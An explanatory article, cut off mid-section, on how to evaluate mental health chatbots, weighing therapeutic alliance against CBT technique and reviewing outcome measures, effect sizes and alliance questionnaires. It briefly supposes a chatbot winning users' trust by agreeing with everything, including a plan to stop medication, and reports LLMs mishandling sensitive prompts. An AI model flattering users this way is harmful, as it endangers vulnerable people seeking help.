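# Evaluating mental health chatbots when outcomes may depend on alliance rather than technique

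## The basic ideas: technique, common factors, alliance and what can be measured

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, usually in writing, about their moods, worries and problems. Some companies offer these programs as a kind of therapy, but people also use ordinary AI assistants this way. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults reported asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. The figure is higher among people who already use chatbots, ranging from 24% to 48.7% in the surveys collected in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

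Researchers mostly agree that psychotherapy helps, but they have long disagreed about why. Some credit the particular procedures that therapists learn, and others credit what all therapies share, above all the relationship between therapist and client. On the first view, an evaluator should check whether a chatbot carries out the procedures correctly, but on the second, that may matter less than whether the user trusts the chatbot and sees the point of what it proposes.

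### Technique

A technique, or specific factor, is a procedure that belongs to a particular therapy. In exposure, for example, a person with an anxiety disorder gradually faces the thing they fear. Another technique, cognitive restructuring, is central to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. The theory is that events set off quick, unexamined thoughts, which cause bad feelings, so correcting a distorted thought should ease the feeling. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes four steps: the client identifies the thought, works out how it is distorted, challenges it (for instance by listing the evidence for and against it) and rebuts it.

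The case study *Transitioning Transdiagnostic CBT from Face-to-Face to Telephone Delivery During the Coronavirus Pandemic* includes a real worksheet. A patient, AB, had been staying at home to avoid infection and expected a panic attack when she next went out. Spoken aloud, the exercise would go something like this, with invented wording but her own content. The therapist asks what she thinks will happen, and she answers, "I'll panic as soon as I'm outside." The therapist asks what makes that likely, and she says she has panicked outside before and may have to go alone this time. Asked what makes it less likely, she says that a relative has offered to help, familiar places don't make her anxious, and she has left the house before without an attack. The therapist then asks how she would put her prediction now, and she says, "It could happen, but probably not if I start somewhere I know." AB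 rated her concern at 50% before the exercise and 30% after it.

The therapist in this version never tells AB that she is wrong. A chatbot that replied "that's very unlikely, you'll be fine" would arguably be right, but it would skip the technique. It might also annoy her. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (2026) used AI-drafted challenges designed as invitations to inspect a thought, because people may resist a text that directly corrects them.

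### Common factors

Common factors are the elements that different therapies share. Cuijpers (2019) lists the alliance between patient and therapist, the patient's expectations, and a rationale that helps patients understand why they have problems and what they can do about them.

Suppose two therapists see the same man for low mood. One tells him that he judges himself too harshly and that they will practise noticing when he does it. The other tells him that he never mourned his father and that they will talk about the loss. With either therapist, he leaves the first session with a reason for his misery, a plan, and the sense that somebody competent expects him to recover. A common-factors theorist thinks these shared elements produce most of the benefit.

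The dispute goes back to Rosenzweig (1936), who asked in *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* why therapies with contradictory theories could all point to cures. He headed the paper with the Dodo's line from *Alice in Wonderland*, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes". The "Dodo bird verdict", named after this line, is the claim that bona fide therapies (those that trained therapists offer in earnest, based on a psychological theory) do about equally well. Rosenzweig assumed equal success only for the purposes of exposition and called the assumption "not well-founded". The verdict still "remains controversial" (Sanders, 2026, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*).

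Technique and common factors are hard to separate in practice. Common factors need some credible technique to attach to, because a therapist cannot offer a convincing rationale for doing nothing in particular. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* makes this point explicitly. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single act can both build the relationship and administer a technique. When AB's therapist asks what evidence points the other way, the question is a step in cognitive restructuring, and it also shows her that someone is listening. An evaluator who tries to label each message in a transcript as either technique or common factor will soon find messages that are both.

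### Alliance: goal, task and bond

The common factor that matters most here is the alliance, also called the working or therapeutic alliance, which is the collaboration between client and therapist. Bordin (1979) gave the standard account in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*. He took the idea from psychoanalysis and argued that it applied to every therapy and to teaching. He said the alliance consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

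Take a user who writes to a chatbot every night because worry about her job keeps her awake.

- **Goal** is what the conversations are for. She wants to decide whether to resign. If the chatbot keeps steering her back to sleep habits, there is no agreement on the goal, however sound the sleep advice.
- **Task** is what each side does to get there. The chatbot proposes that she write down each worry in the evening with the evidence for and against it. She may see how this would help her decide about the job, or it may look like homework for its own sake. Bordin was convinced that a task works to the extent that the therapist links it vividly to the client's own sense of the problem.
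- **Bond** is the trust and attachment between the two. It might show in the third week, when she mentions that she has been drinking to get to sleep, which she has told nobody else.

Bordin thought that different therapies need different kinds of bond. A therapist who gives a client a form for recording daily behaviour creates one kind, and a therapist who shares their own feelings creates another, but neither is necessarily stronger. Liking the therapist is only part of the alliance. A user can be very fond of a chatbot without having agreed on any goal or task with it, so a measure that captures only fondness will overstate the collaboration.

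Bordin predicted that the strength of the alliance, more than its kind, would be the major factor in change, though he admitted that there was little direct evidence for this yet. He was writing about alliances between people. Researchers now use the term digital therapeutic alliance for the alliance that a user may form with an app or chatbot, but the shared name is not evidence that the two are the same. Rubin and colleagues doubt that they are. They argue that AI can recognise an emotion but cannot share it or care about the person who has it, and that effortless empathy does not make users feel that they matter. This argument is theoretical, and they call for studies to test it.

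### Kinds of chatbot

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines rule-based chatbots as programs that follow set rules, decision trees or fixed options and cannot generate their own content. Their forerunner was Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which picked out keywords and turned them into questions. If a user mentioned their mother, it asked them to say more about her. Users still found it comforting, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. The best-known modern example was Woebot, launched in 2017 and discontinued in 2025.

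Purpose-built therapy chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. Developers adapt the LLM to deliver some form of treatment. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, has the most-discussed trial, and Ash, from the company Slingshot AI, is a commercial example. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also run on LLMs, but their makers built them for all kinds of requests, and users just start talking to them about a divorce or a panic attack.

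Many products fall in between. Wysa began as a rule-based chatbot and now uses generative AI within a fixed framework. On Character.ai, a site for conversations with invented characters, one called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly had nearly 20 million chats.

What an evaluator can check depends on the kind of chatbot. With a scripted chatbot, an evaluator can read the whole script before any patient sees it. An LLM writes a new reply each time, so an evaluator can only sample its behaviour. Companies also update closed models often and without notice, so a result applies only to the version tested on that date. A general-purpose assistant may have no treatment manual to compare its transcripts with, because nobody has specified which treatment it should deliver.

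### The things an evaluation can measure

Evaluations of these programs measure symptom change, process, competence or safety, and sometimes more than one of them.

**Symptom change** is whether people feel less ill afterwards. The usual tool for depression is the PHQ-9, which is based on the nine diagnostic criteria for depression (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, *The PHQ-9*, 2001). Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way with seven questions. Its totals run from 0 to 21, and scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

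Neither score is a diagnosis. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, compared the GAD-7 with professional interviews of 965 primary care patients. A threshold of 10 identified 89% of the patients who had generalised anxiety disorder, but only 29% of those who scored 10 or more had it. If a chatbot trial recruited people with scores of 10 or more from a similar population, they would be anxious, but most would not have the disorder.

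One of the nine PHQ-9 questions asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so somebody has to read the answers promptly and be ready to act. Golden and Aboujaoude warn that a chatbot that asks the questions itself may change how people answer if it rewords the items, reorders them or works them into a conversation. They would treat such scores as provisional until studies compare them with scores from the standard form.

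**Process** covers what happens between user and chatbot during treatment. It includes alliance, which evaluators usually measure with a user questionnaire, and engagement, meaning how many messages people send, on how many days, and when they stop. Participants in the Therabot trial sent an average of 260 messages each. A count like that is ambiguous by itself, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps or because they find it hard to leave.

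**Competence** is the skill the chatbot shows in the transcript. A human rater or another language model reads the conversation and judges, for example, whether the chatbot found out what the user was thinking before challenging the thought, and whether it asked for evidence or just reassured the user.

**Safety** is whether the chatbot causes harm or fails someone in danger. Moore and colleagues tested widely used LLMs and found, according to Golden and Aboujaoude's summary, that the models responded inappropriately to roughly one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but averages would be a poor guide to safety in any case, because even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or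 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a model mishandled one in a thousand of those users, that would be about 1,200 people a week.

### Correlation and effect size

Nearly every study of this subject reports correlations. A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements move together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the GAD-7 and another anxiety questionnaire, the Beck Anxiety Inventory, so people who scored high on one mostly scored high on the other. The correlation between the GAD-7 and the number of visits to a doctor was 0.22, a tendency with many exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measurements have in common, which is about 52% for the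 two questionnaires and 5% for the GAD-7 and doctor visits. A correlation alone is not enough to establish what causes what. If users who report a strong alliance also improve more, the alliance may have helped them, or they may have come to like the chatbot because they were already getting better.

A standardised effect size expresses the difference between two groups in units that can be compared across studies using different questionnaires. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for small samples. If 50 people use a chatbot and end with an average PHQ-9 score of 9, 50 people on a waiting list end at 12, and the standard deviation is 6, the difference is 3 points, or 0.50 standard deviations. The correction reduces this to a *g* of about 0.496. By convention,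 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average chatbot user does better than about 69% of the waiting list.

Du and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 2020 to 2025 this way. For depression, rule-based chatbots had a *g* of 0.27, which would be about a point and a half on the PHQ-9 in the example. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.02 to 0.51. LLM chatbots had a higher estimate, 0.41, but their interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and a very large benefit. The higher estimate is not evidence that LLM chatbots work better, because there were too few studies of them to tell.

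### Which claim is under test

A chatbot can do well on some of the four kinds of measure and poorly on others. Therabot did well on two in a trial with 210 adults. Its users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list, and their alliance scores were comparable to the norms for human outpatient therapy. But clinicians reviewed its messages throughout, so the trial doesn't show how safe it would be without supervision, and neither result measures how skilfully it delivered CBT. Another chatbot might work through the four steps of cognitive restructuring flawlessly but lose its users after two days. A third might get high bond scores by agreeing with everything users say, including a plan to stop taking medication.

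So the evaluator has to settle which claim is under test before choosing an instrument. Testing whether a chatbot reduces depression requires PHQ-9 scores and a comparison group, while testing whether it delivers CBT requires transcripts and someone qualified to judge them. Developers' wording often doesn't make the claim clear. Lyra Health, a mental health company, launched a generative AI product in late 2025 and marketed it as "clinical-grade", a label that, as Golden and Aboujaoude point out, has no agreed definition. An evaluator given a brief like that should ask the company which of the four it means.

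## Deciding how much weight alliance and technique deserve

An evaluator with a limited budget may have to choose between asking users about their alliance with a chatbot and paying experts to check how well it delivers CBT. Research on human therapy is the best guide to that choice, because researchers have studied alliance between people for decades and have barely begun to study it with chatbots.

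### The correlation between alliance and outcome

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, alliance measured during treatment had an average correlation of 0.278 with outcome at the end (confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). A 2011 meta-analysis of 190 samples found nearly the same correlation.

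Squaring 0.278 gives 0.077, so alliance and outcome share about 8% of their variation. Someone whose alliance score is one standard deviation above average can expect to end therapy about 0.28 standard deviations better off than average. If the standard deviation of the PHQ-9 is 6 points, as in the earlier example, that comes to 1.7 points. Flückiger and colleagues also convert the correlation into a standardised effect size of 0.58. This figure compares patients who had better and worse alliances, all of them in therapy, so comparing it with the 0.27 for rule-based chatbots doesn't show that alliance does twice as much as a chatbot.

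People also misread the 8% of variation in outcomes that alliance explains. The other 92% includes how ill people were at the start, life events during treatment, and errors in the questionnaires, as well as any effect of technique. Alliance can also contribute a lot to recovery while explaining little of the variation. If every therapist in a study built an equally good alliance, alliance would explain none of the differences between patients' outcomes, even if nobody could have recovered without it. The same is true of technique in a trial where all the therapists follow one manual closely.

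Researchers have found a correlation between alliance and outcome nearly everywhere they have looked. It was 0.20 in CBT, 0.24 in psychodynamic therapy and 0.28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences between types of therapy were not statistically significant. It was about the same whether clients, therapists or outside observers rated the alliance. It was weaker for people with substance use disorders (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15), so an evaluator of a chatbot for either group should expect a weaker link between alliance and outcome.

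However, results differ between studies, and roughly 71% of that variability reflected real differences rather than chance. The researchers used 39 different alliance measures, and even the four best-established ones share less than half their variance. Samples added since the 2011 meta-analysis had a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.26 for the older ones. Flückiger and colleagues suspect shorter questionnaires may be part of the reason. Chatbot researchers also use short questionnaires, so 0.22, or about 5% of the variation, is probably the better planning figure.

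### Which comes first

Patients may rate the alliance highly because they are already getting better. Consistent with this, alliance measured in the last three sessions correlates 0.30 with outcome, compared with 0.22 for alliance measured in the first five. Flückiger and colleagues offer another explanation, that things measured close together usually correlate more strongly. Under either explanation, giving the alliance questionnaire on the last day of a chatbot trial will probably produce a higher correlation that is harder to interpret.

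Measuring alliance early helps, but symptoms can also fall early, so researchers try to control for the change that has already happened. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study by Meyer and colleagues in which patients used an internet program alongside their usual care. Patients with higher alliance scores after three weeks had larger reductions in symptoms, even after the researchers controlled for early symptom change. Other studies in the same review had conflicting results. Berger and colleagues found that patients' alliance ratings at six weeks predicted outcome in face-to-face therapy but not when therapists combined it with a digital program, while Ly and colleagues found the reverse.

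A third factor may produce both a good alliance and a good outcome. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, using 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Some of the original studies had adjusted for patients' characteristics at intake, some for what happened in treatment (such as how skilfully the therapist delivered it), and some for both. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without the adjustments. This is decent evidence that alliance is more than a by-product of mild illness or good technique. But researchers can adjust only for factors that were measured, so an unmeasured one could still explain some of the correlation.

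A more demanding test compares patients with themselves over time. *Distinct roles of state-like and trait-like patient–therapist alliance in psychotherapy* (Zilcha-Mano and Fisher, 2022) distinguishes a patient's general tendency to form strong alliances from changes in the alliance during treatment. This matters to chatbot developers because alliance could correlate with outcome across patients even if strengthening a particular patient's alliance did nothing for her. For example, trusting people with good friends might get on well with any therapist and also recover faster.

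Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, ran this kind of test on 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 patients. They looked at the first seven sessions and compared each score with the patient's own average. Patients usually rated their symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end. This gave the researchers two things to estimate:

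- **From alliance to symptoms.** When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above her own average, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for her current symptoms. The confidence interval ran from 0.038 to 0.092.
- **From symptoms to alliance.** When her symptoms were one standard deviation above her average at the start of a session, she rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower at the end of it. The interval ran from 0.081 to 0.215.

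The influence seems to go both ways. The second effect looks more than twice as large as the first, but the researchers warn against comparing them because the first spans about a week and the second about 50 minutes.

The first effect is small. If a woman's PHQ-9 score typically moves 3 points around her own average, an unusually good session predicts a score about 0.2 points lower the following week. Small weekly effects can build on each other, and the researchers describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance and lower symptoms reinforce each other. The link from alliance to later symptoms was weaker in patients with severe symptoms. On the reported figures, it falls from 0.065 to about 0.04 for someone whose average symptoms are one standard deviation worse than other patients'. Another weakness is that the patients rated both the alliance and their symptoms, so someone inclined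 to report that everything is fine will do so on both forms.

Researchers have also tested whether alliance mediates the effect of treatment, meaning that treatment strengthens the alliance and the stronger alliance then reduces symptoms. According to *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory*, a review by Baier and colleagues found this pattern in 70% of the studies that had tested for it. Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt (2024), in *A Narrative Review of the Active Ingredients in Psychotherapy*, describe that review's results as mixed. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the studies found the pattern, but a count of positive studies doesn't show how large the effect was, and the studies differed in when they measured alliance and how they analysed it.

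*Psychotherapy Works* offers some further support, reporting that therapists whose alliances are better on average also get somewhat better results. A patient's trusting nature can't easily explain that unless trusting patients tend to see the same therapists. But therapists who are good at building alliances may also be good at other things, including technique.

The obvious way to find out how much alliance matters would be to vary it at random and keep everything else the same. This is hard to do ethically with human therapists, since half the patients would get a deliberately worse relationship. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, suggest that chatbots could help avoid this problem. Developers can give two groups the same exercises in different conversational styles, with enough people to detect a small effect.

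### The evidence on technique

If outcomes depend mostly on technique, therapies with different techniques should sometimes produce different results. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) surveys meta-analyses of trials that compared therapies directly, and the size of the difference varied with the therapies and conditions compared. In one meta-analysis, CBT beat psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety by 0.56 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.03. In another, EMDR, a trauma treatment that pairs painful memories with guided eye movements, beat CBT by 0.43, though results varied widely between trials. For depression, CBT was only 0.10 standard deviations better than supportive therapy, which consists largely of listening and encouragement, and that difference was not statistically significant.

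Supporters of common factors regard the significant differences as artefacts. They have some support, because trials tend to favour the therapy that the investigators believe in, and differences between therapies shrink when meta-analysts control for this researcher allegiance.

Even if all therapies did equally well, that would not show that common factors explain their effects. Common factors would lead to equal results, but so would several techniques that worked about equally well in different ways, just as a diet and a running programme can take the same weight off two people.

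Component studies address the question more directly by randomly assigning some patients to a full treatment and others to a version with one ingredient removed or added. If people who never practise cognitive restructuring recover as well as people who do, the ingredient appears to be dispensable. Herbener and colleagues report that these studies tend to find no difference, which appears to count against the importance of technique.

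The case for technique may be stronger than it looks, because most of these studies may have been too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, a trial needs about 390 people in each group. With 50 in each group, the chance is about 17%, so a run of small studies would mostly detect no effect even if every ingredient made a modest difference. Ingredients may also depend on each other. AB, the patient who feared a panic attack outdoors, can challenge her prediction on a worksheet, but a walk to a familiar place gives her much better evidence. A trial that removed the walk and kept the worksheet might make the worksheet look useless.

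Studies of how techniques work have also given little support to the theories behind specific therapies. If CBT works by changing beliefs, beliefs should change before symptoms do. Herbener and colleagues found little or no support for this kind of sequence in studies that measured beliefs and symptoms at different times. They found the same for interpersonal therapy and acceptance and commitment therapy.

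*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) summarises work by Ewbank and colleagues, who used machine learning to classify the content of large numbers of online CBT sessions. Patients were more likely to improve when their therapists spent more time on cognitive and behavioural techniques, and too much talk unrelated to treatment was associated with worse results. This evidence has the same weakness as the alliance correlation, because motivated patients probably make it easier for therapists to use these techniques. Ewbank and colleagues also found that patients who said they wanted to change were more likely to improve.

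Cuijpers and colleagues would call a factor a cause only if it changes before the outcome does, more of it brings more improvement, and nothing else accounts for both changes. They also require supporting experiments and a strong theory. In 2019 they judged that no factor, common or specific, met these criteria. The session-by-session results of 2020 strengthen the evidence that alliance changes before the outcome does, but the experiments are still mostly missing.

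Their criticism therefore applies to both sides and does not show that alliance is unimportant, but it does undermine dividing the credit for improvement into percentages. Clinicians still cite a pie chart that Lambert published in 1992, which attributed 30% of improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to things outside therapy. Those figures were rough impressions of the literature. A 2012 meta-analysis by Cuijpers's own group estimated about 50% for common factors and 17% for specific ones, but Cuijpers and colleagues now warn against relying on that as well, because of biased studies and researcher allegiance. Neither set of figures is reliable enough to justify giving warmth twice as many points as technique in an evaluation.

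### Programs with little or no therapist

Programs that people use alone are relevant to the dispute because their users have no therapist with whom to form an alliance. In a 2017 trial of Woebot, 70 people got either the rule-based chatbot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, the chatbot users had lower depression scores, with an effect size of 0.44. More recent pooled estimates for rule-based chatbots, such as the 0.27 from Du and colleagues, are smaller but still above zero. So people can get some benefit without a human therapist.

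It is less clear what produced the benefit. Woebot taught CBT techniques through conversation, which an e-book does not offer. Woebot's users may have improved because they practised the techniques more, because they felt accompanied, or because they expected more from a new technology. The trial is therefore consistent with both the alliance and the technique accounts. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a control group with a chatbot that is equally pleasant to talk to but teaches no techniques.

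Alliance also matters in online treatment. In the 2018 meta-analysis, its correlation with outcome in internet-based therapy was 0.275 across 23 samples, almost identical to the face-to-face figure. Most of the detailed studies, though, involve a human therapist in some role. *Comparison of the Working Alliance in Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Doukani, Quartagno and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in nine European countries that assigned 476 people with depression to a blend of face-to-face CBT and a digital program, and 467 to usual care. After three months, the blended group scored 5.67 points higher on a 12-item alliance questionnaire. In that group, each extra point was associated with a PHQ-9 score 0.12 points lower.

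Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 PHQ-9 points, which is the most that the difference in alliance could account for if the whole association were causal. That assumption is generous because patients filled in both questionnaires at the same time, so nobody can tell whether alliance or symptoms changed first. Usual care also ranged from face-to-face CBT to monitoring by a family doctor, so some patients in that group may have had little contact with anyone they could form an alliance with.

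Doukani and colleagues also found that the link between alliance and lower depression was stronger among people who found the program easy to use. A badly designed app might therefore weaken the benefit of a good relationship. Because a chatbot is both the app and the partner in that relationship, an evaluator should ask about ease of use separately. Otherwise, a complaint about the login page may affect the alliance score.

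Measuring alliance only once can also miss its link to outcome. In *Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder*, a 2025 trial, alliance in any one week did not correlate significantly with outcome, but an increase in the therapist's rating of the alliance over the course of treatment did. The researchers suggest that therapists may be better at noticing how engaged a patient is. A chatbot has no therapist to rate the alliance, so an evaluator would have to estimate engagement from usage records.

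### Wampold's three routes, and which of them a chatbot can use

Bruce Wampold, an American psychologist and co-author of the 2018 meta-analysis, developed the contextual model, the best-known modern theory of common factors. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe it, patient and therapist must first form a basic bond, strong enough that the patient comes back and takes part. Therapy then helps in three ways.

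**The real relationship** is the personal relationship between two people who are genuine with each other and see each other accurately. Contact with someone who cares is supposed to be healing in itself, especially for people who have few good relationships. Of the three routes, this is the most doubtful for a chatbot. Herbener and Damholdt share the doubts of Rubin and colleagues and describe a "genuineness gap" between a chatbot's friendly behaviour and the user's awareness that there is nobody behind it. For example, a man might tell his therapist that he once stole from his mother, and expect contempt. If the therapist stays kind, he learns that somebody can know this about him and still think well of him, whereas if a chatbot stays kind, he may conclude only that chatbots are kind to everyone.

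Some people, however, describe companion chatbots as if they understood and cared, and lonely people may be more inclined to do so. For them the gap might be small or absent, at least while they are talking. Herbener and Damholdt acknowledge that their theory has only indirect support so far, mostly from studies outside therapy. They recommend against using chatbots for people who need the relationship itself to get better. This sounds sensible, but clinicians have no established way of identifying those people.

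The expectations route is the hope that patients get from a rationale and a plan. A chatbot can supply both but may lack credibility, a problem Herbener and Damholdt call the "credibility gap." They cite a study in which people found relationship advice less helpful and less empathic when they believed a chatbot had written it. But some users may trust a machine more because they expect it to be impartial, for example if they belong to a group that doctors have treated badly.

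Credibility can also change while the chatbot stays the same. Internet-delivered CBT gradually won official recognition, and Herbener and Damholdt think this may explain why patients now like it nearly as much as face-to-face treatment. News coverage or a regulator's approval could raise or lower users' expectations of a chatbot during a trial, so evaluators should record what users expect before they start using the chatbot, and note the date.

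Wampold thinks techniques help by raising people's expectations and by getting them to do healthy things, such as seeing friends or thinking less harshly about themselves. He disagrees with the usual theory of CBT about why this helps. He holds that thinking more kindly about themselves is good for people whether or not distorted thoughts caused their depression.

A chatbot seems well placed to use this route, because it can propose an exercise and ask about it the next day. The disagreement over why exercises help also affects how an evaluator should read a competence score. If restructuring has to repair a particular distortion, a chatbot that never identifies the distortion has not delivered the treatment. If Wampold is right, the omission may hardly matter, as long as the user believes in the exercise and does something healthy as a result. On either view, listening warmly is not enough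 if the chatbot never proposes anything.

There is little direct evidence on how chatbot therapy might work. In their 2024 review, Herbener and colleagues found 17 relevant studies, many with methodological problems. The studies dealt with the relationship, changes in thinking, and emotional venting, which is the relief people get from putting feelings into words. Venting requires no particular technique, and perhaps not much of a relationship either, since people also get relief from writing in a diary. Some of the benefit that seems to come from alliance with a chatbot could therefore come from venting.

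### What to measure if either side is right

If technique produces the improvement, an evaluator needs expert ratings of the transcripts and a record of whether users did the exercises. If alliance produces it, the evaluator needs users' own ratings of goal, task and bond, starting in the first week or two and repeated, with a symptom score each time. Without the symptom scores, nobody can tell whether the alliance improved before the users did.

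Measuring both alliance and technique is safer because measuring only one can lead to serious mistakes, and adding the other takes little effort. Suppose a company has one version of its chatbot that delivers CBT accurately but seems cold to users, and another that users love but that botches the exercises. An evaluator who scores only technique will choose the cold version, and if alliance matters, its users will benefit less or leave. Scoring only alliance will favor the likeable version, whose users will spend weeks on exercises that do nothing if technique matters. The company already has the transcripts it needs to score technique, and a short alliance questionnaire takes users a few minutes.

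Scores for alliance and technique should stay separate. Flückiger and colleagues print part of a CBT session in which a client complains that his thought diary is silly. The therapist asks about the complaint rather than insisting on the diary, and learns that the client is afraid of what an honest diary might reveal and unsure whether his wife should read it. A rater with a CBT checklist might mark the therapist down for leaving the diary unreviewed, while a rater looking for agreement on tasks would probably mark him up. Averaging the two marks would rate the therapist as mediocre, which is wrong by either rater's standard.

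Neither alliance scores nor technique scores can replace a measure of symptom change. Suppose a redesign raises users' alliance scores by half a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.22 and a PHQ-9 standard deviation of 6, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.22 × 6, or about 0.7 points on the PHQ-9, assuming the whole correlation is causal and carries over from human therapists to chatbots. A company that reports such a gain in alliance has a reason to run a trial with symptom scores, but it can't yet say that the redesign makes people better. If alliance and technique scores lead to different conclusions and there are no symptom data, the evaluator should report the disagreement and leave it unresolved.

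## Choosing a questionnaire that asks users about alliance

Many chatbot studies don't measure users' alliance with the chatbot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review, found that most of the studies it covered reported satisfaction or usability instead. Neither is a good substitute, because liking a chatbot is only part of an alliance with it.

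An evaluator who does want to ask about alliance has several questionnaires to choose from:

| Questionnaire | Length and scoring | Users rate, for example, whether | Change for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Alliance Inventory, short revised form (WAI-SR) | 12 items, 1 to 5; average of four items each for goal, task and bond | they and the therapist agree on what to work on | Chatbot's name in place of "therapist" |
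| Session Rating Scale (SRS) | 4 items, 0 to 10; sum, up to 40 | they felt heard and respected | "Chatbot" in place of "therapist" |
| Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) | 25 items, 1 to 7; average of five subscales | they can share things they are usually ashamed of | 16 of 28 human items reworded, 4 dropped, 1 added |
| Digital Working Alliance Inventory (DWAI) | 6 items, 1 to 7; sum, 6 to 42 | they trust the app to guide them to their goals | New short items, including one on ease of use |
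| eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory (ETAI) | 6 items, 1 to 7, in a recent trial protocol | the program makes them feel responsible for keeping at it | Three digital subscales added to goal, task and bond |
| MM-DTA | 39 items | the app is flexible enough for them | New items drawn from app users' experiences |

### Questionnaires from human therapy

The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) turns Bordin's goal, task and bond into questions. The original has 36 items, and clients, therapists and outside observers each have their own version. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* reports a Cronbach's alpha between 0.86 and 0.98 for the WAI. Alpha measures how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and researchers tend to want at least 0.7.

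Nobody can fill in the therapist's version for a chatbot. That may be a loss because, according to the same source, therapists' and observers' ratings have tracked outcomes better than clients' ratings, and clients' ratings also run higher. But Flückiger and colleagues, who had much broader evidence, found about the same correlation with outcome whoever did the rating.

Most chatbot evaluators will want the 12-item WAI-SR. *CARE* (2026), which describes a way to estimate alliance with language models, gives the standard scoring. Clients rate each item from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and the evaluator averages the four items in each subscale. Other researchers label the lowest answer "never" or "rarely". The difference matters a little, because a user who has felt appreciated once in three weeks could honestly tick "seldom" but not "never", so evaluators should publish the exact wording they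 used.

Adapting the WAI-SR takes a few minutes. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of the chatbot Clare, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) only replaced "therapist" with "Clare". But the evaluator also has to decide whom or what the items are about. *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* describes a version for guided internet programs in which the bond items concern the psychologist who supports the patient, while the goal and task items concern the program. In *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression*, participants rated their alliance with a contact person they never dealt with. If clinicians sometimes step into a chatbot's conversations, users need to know whether they are rating the chatbot, the clinicians or the whole service.

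The Session Rating Scale is even shorter, and therapists commonly give it at the end of each session. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) used it with an LLM chatbot. Caregivers rated whether they felt heard, whether the session covered what they wanted to talk about, whether the approach suited them, and how satisfied they were overall. General satisfaction is a quarter of the total score, and each of the other aspects has only one question. These limitations are reasonable when people fill in the scale after every conversation, but they make it a poor choice for an evaluation that asks only once.

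### Questionnaires rewritten for apps

The Agnew Relationship Measure (ARM), another scale from human therapy, divides alliance into bond, partnership, confidence in the therapist, openness (feeling free to disclose things) and client initiative (feeling in charge of one's own recovery). Berry, Salter and colleagues (2018) adapted it into the mARM in *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions*. They first interviewed nine people who had used an app for early psychosis. They then replaced "therapist" with "app" in all 28 items and asked 14 service users and 10 mental health staff how relevant each item was. If any participant called an item irrelevant or suggested other wording, the team discussed it and dropped it if they couldn't find wording that suited an app.

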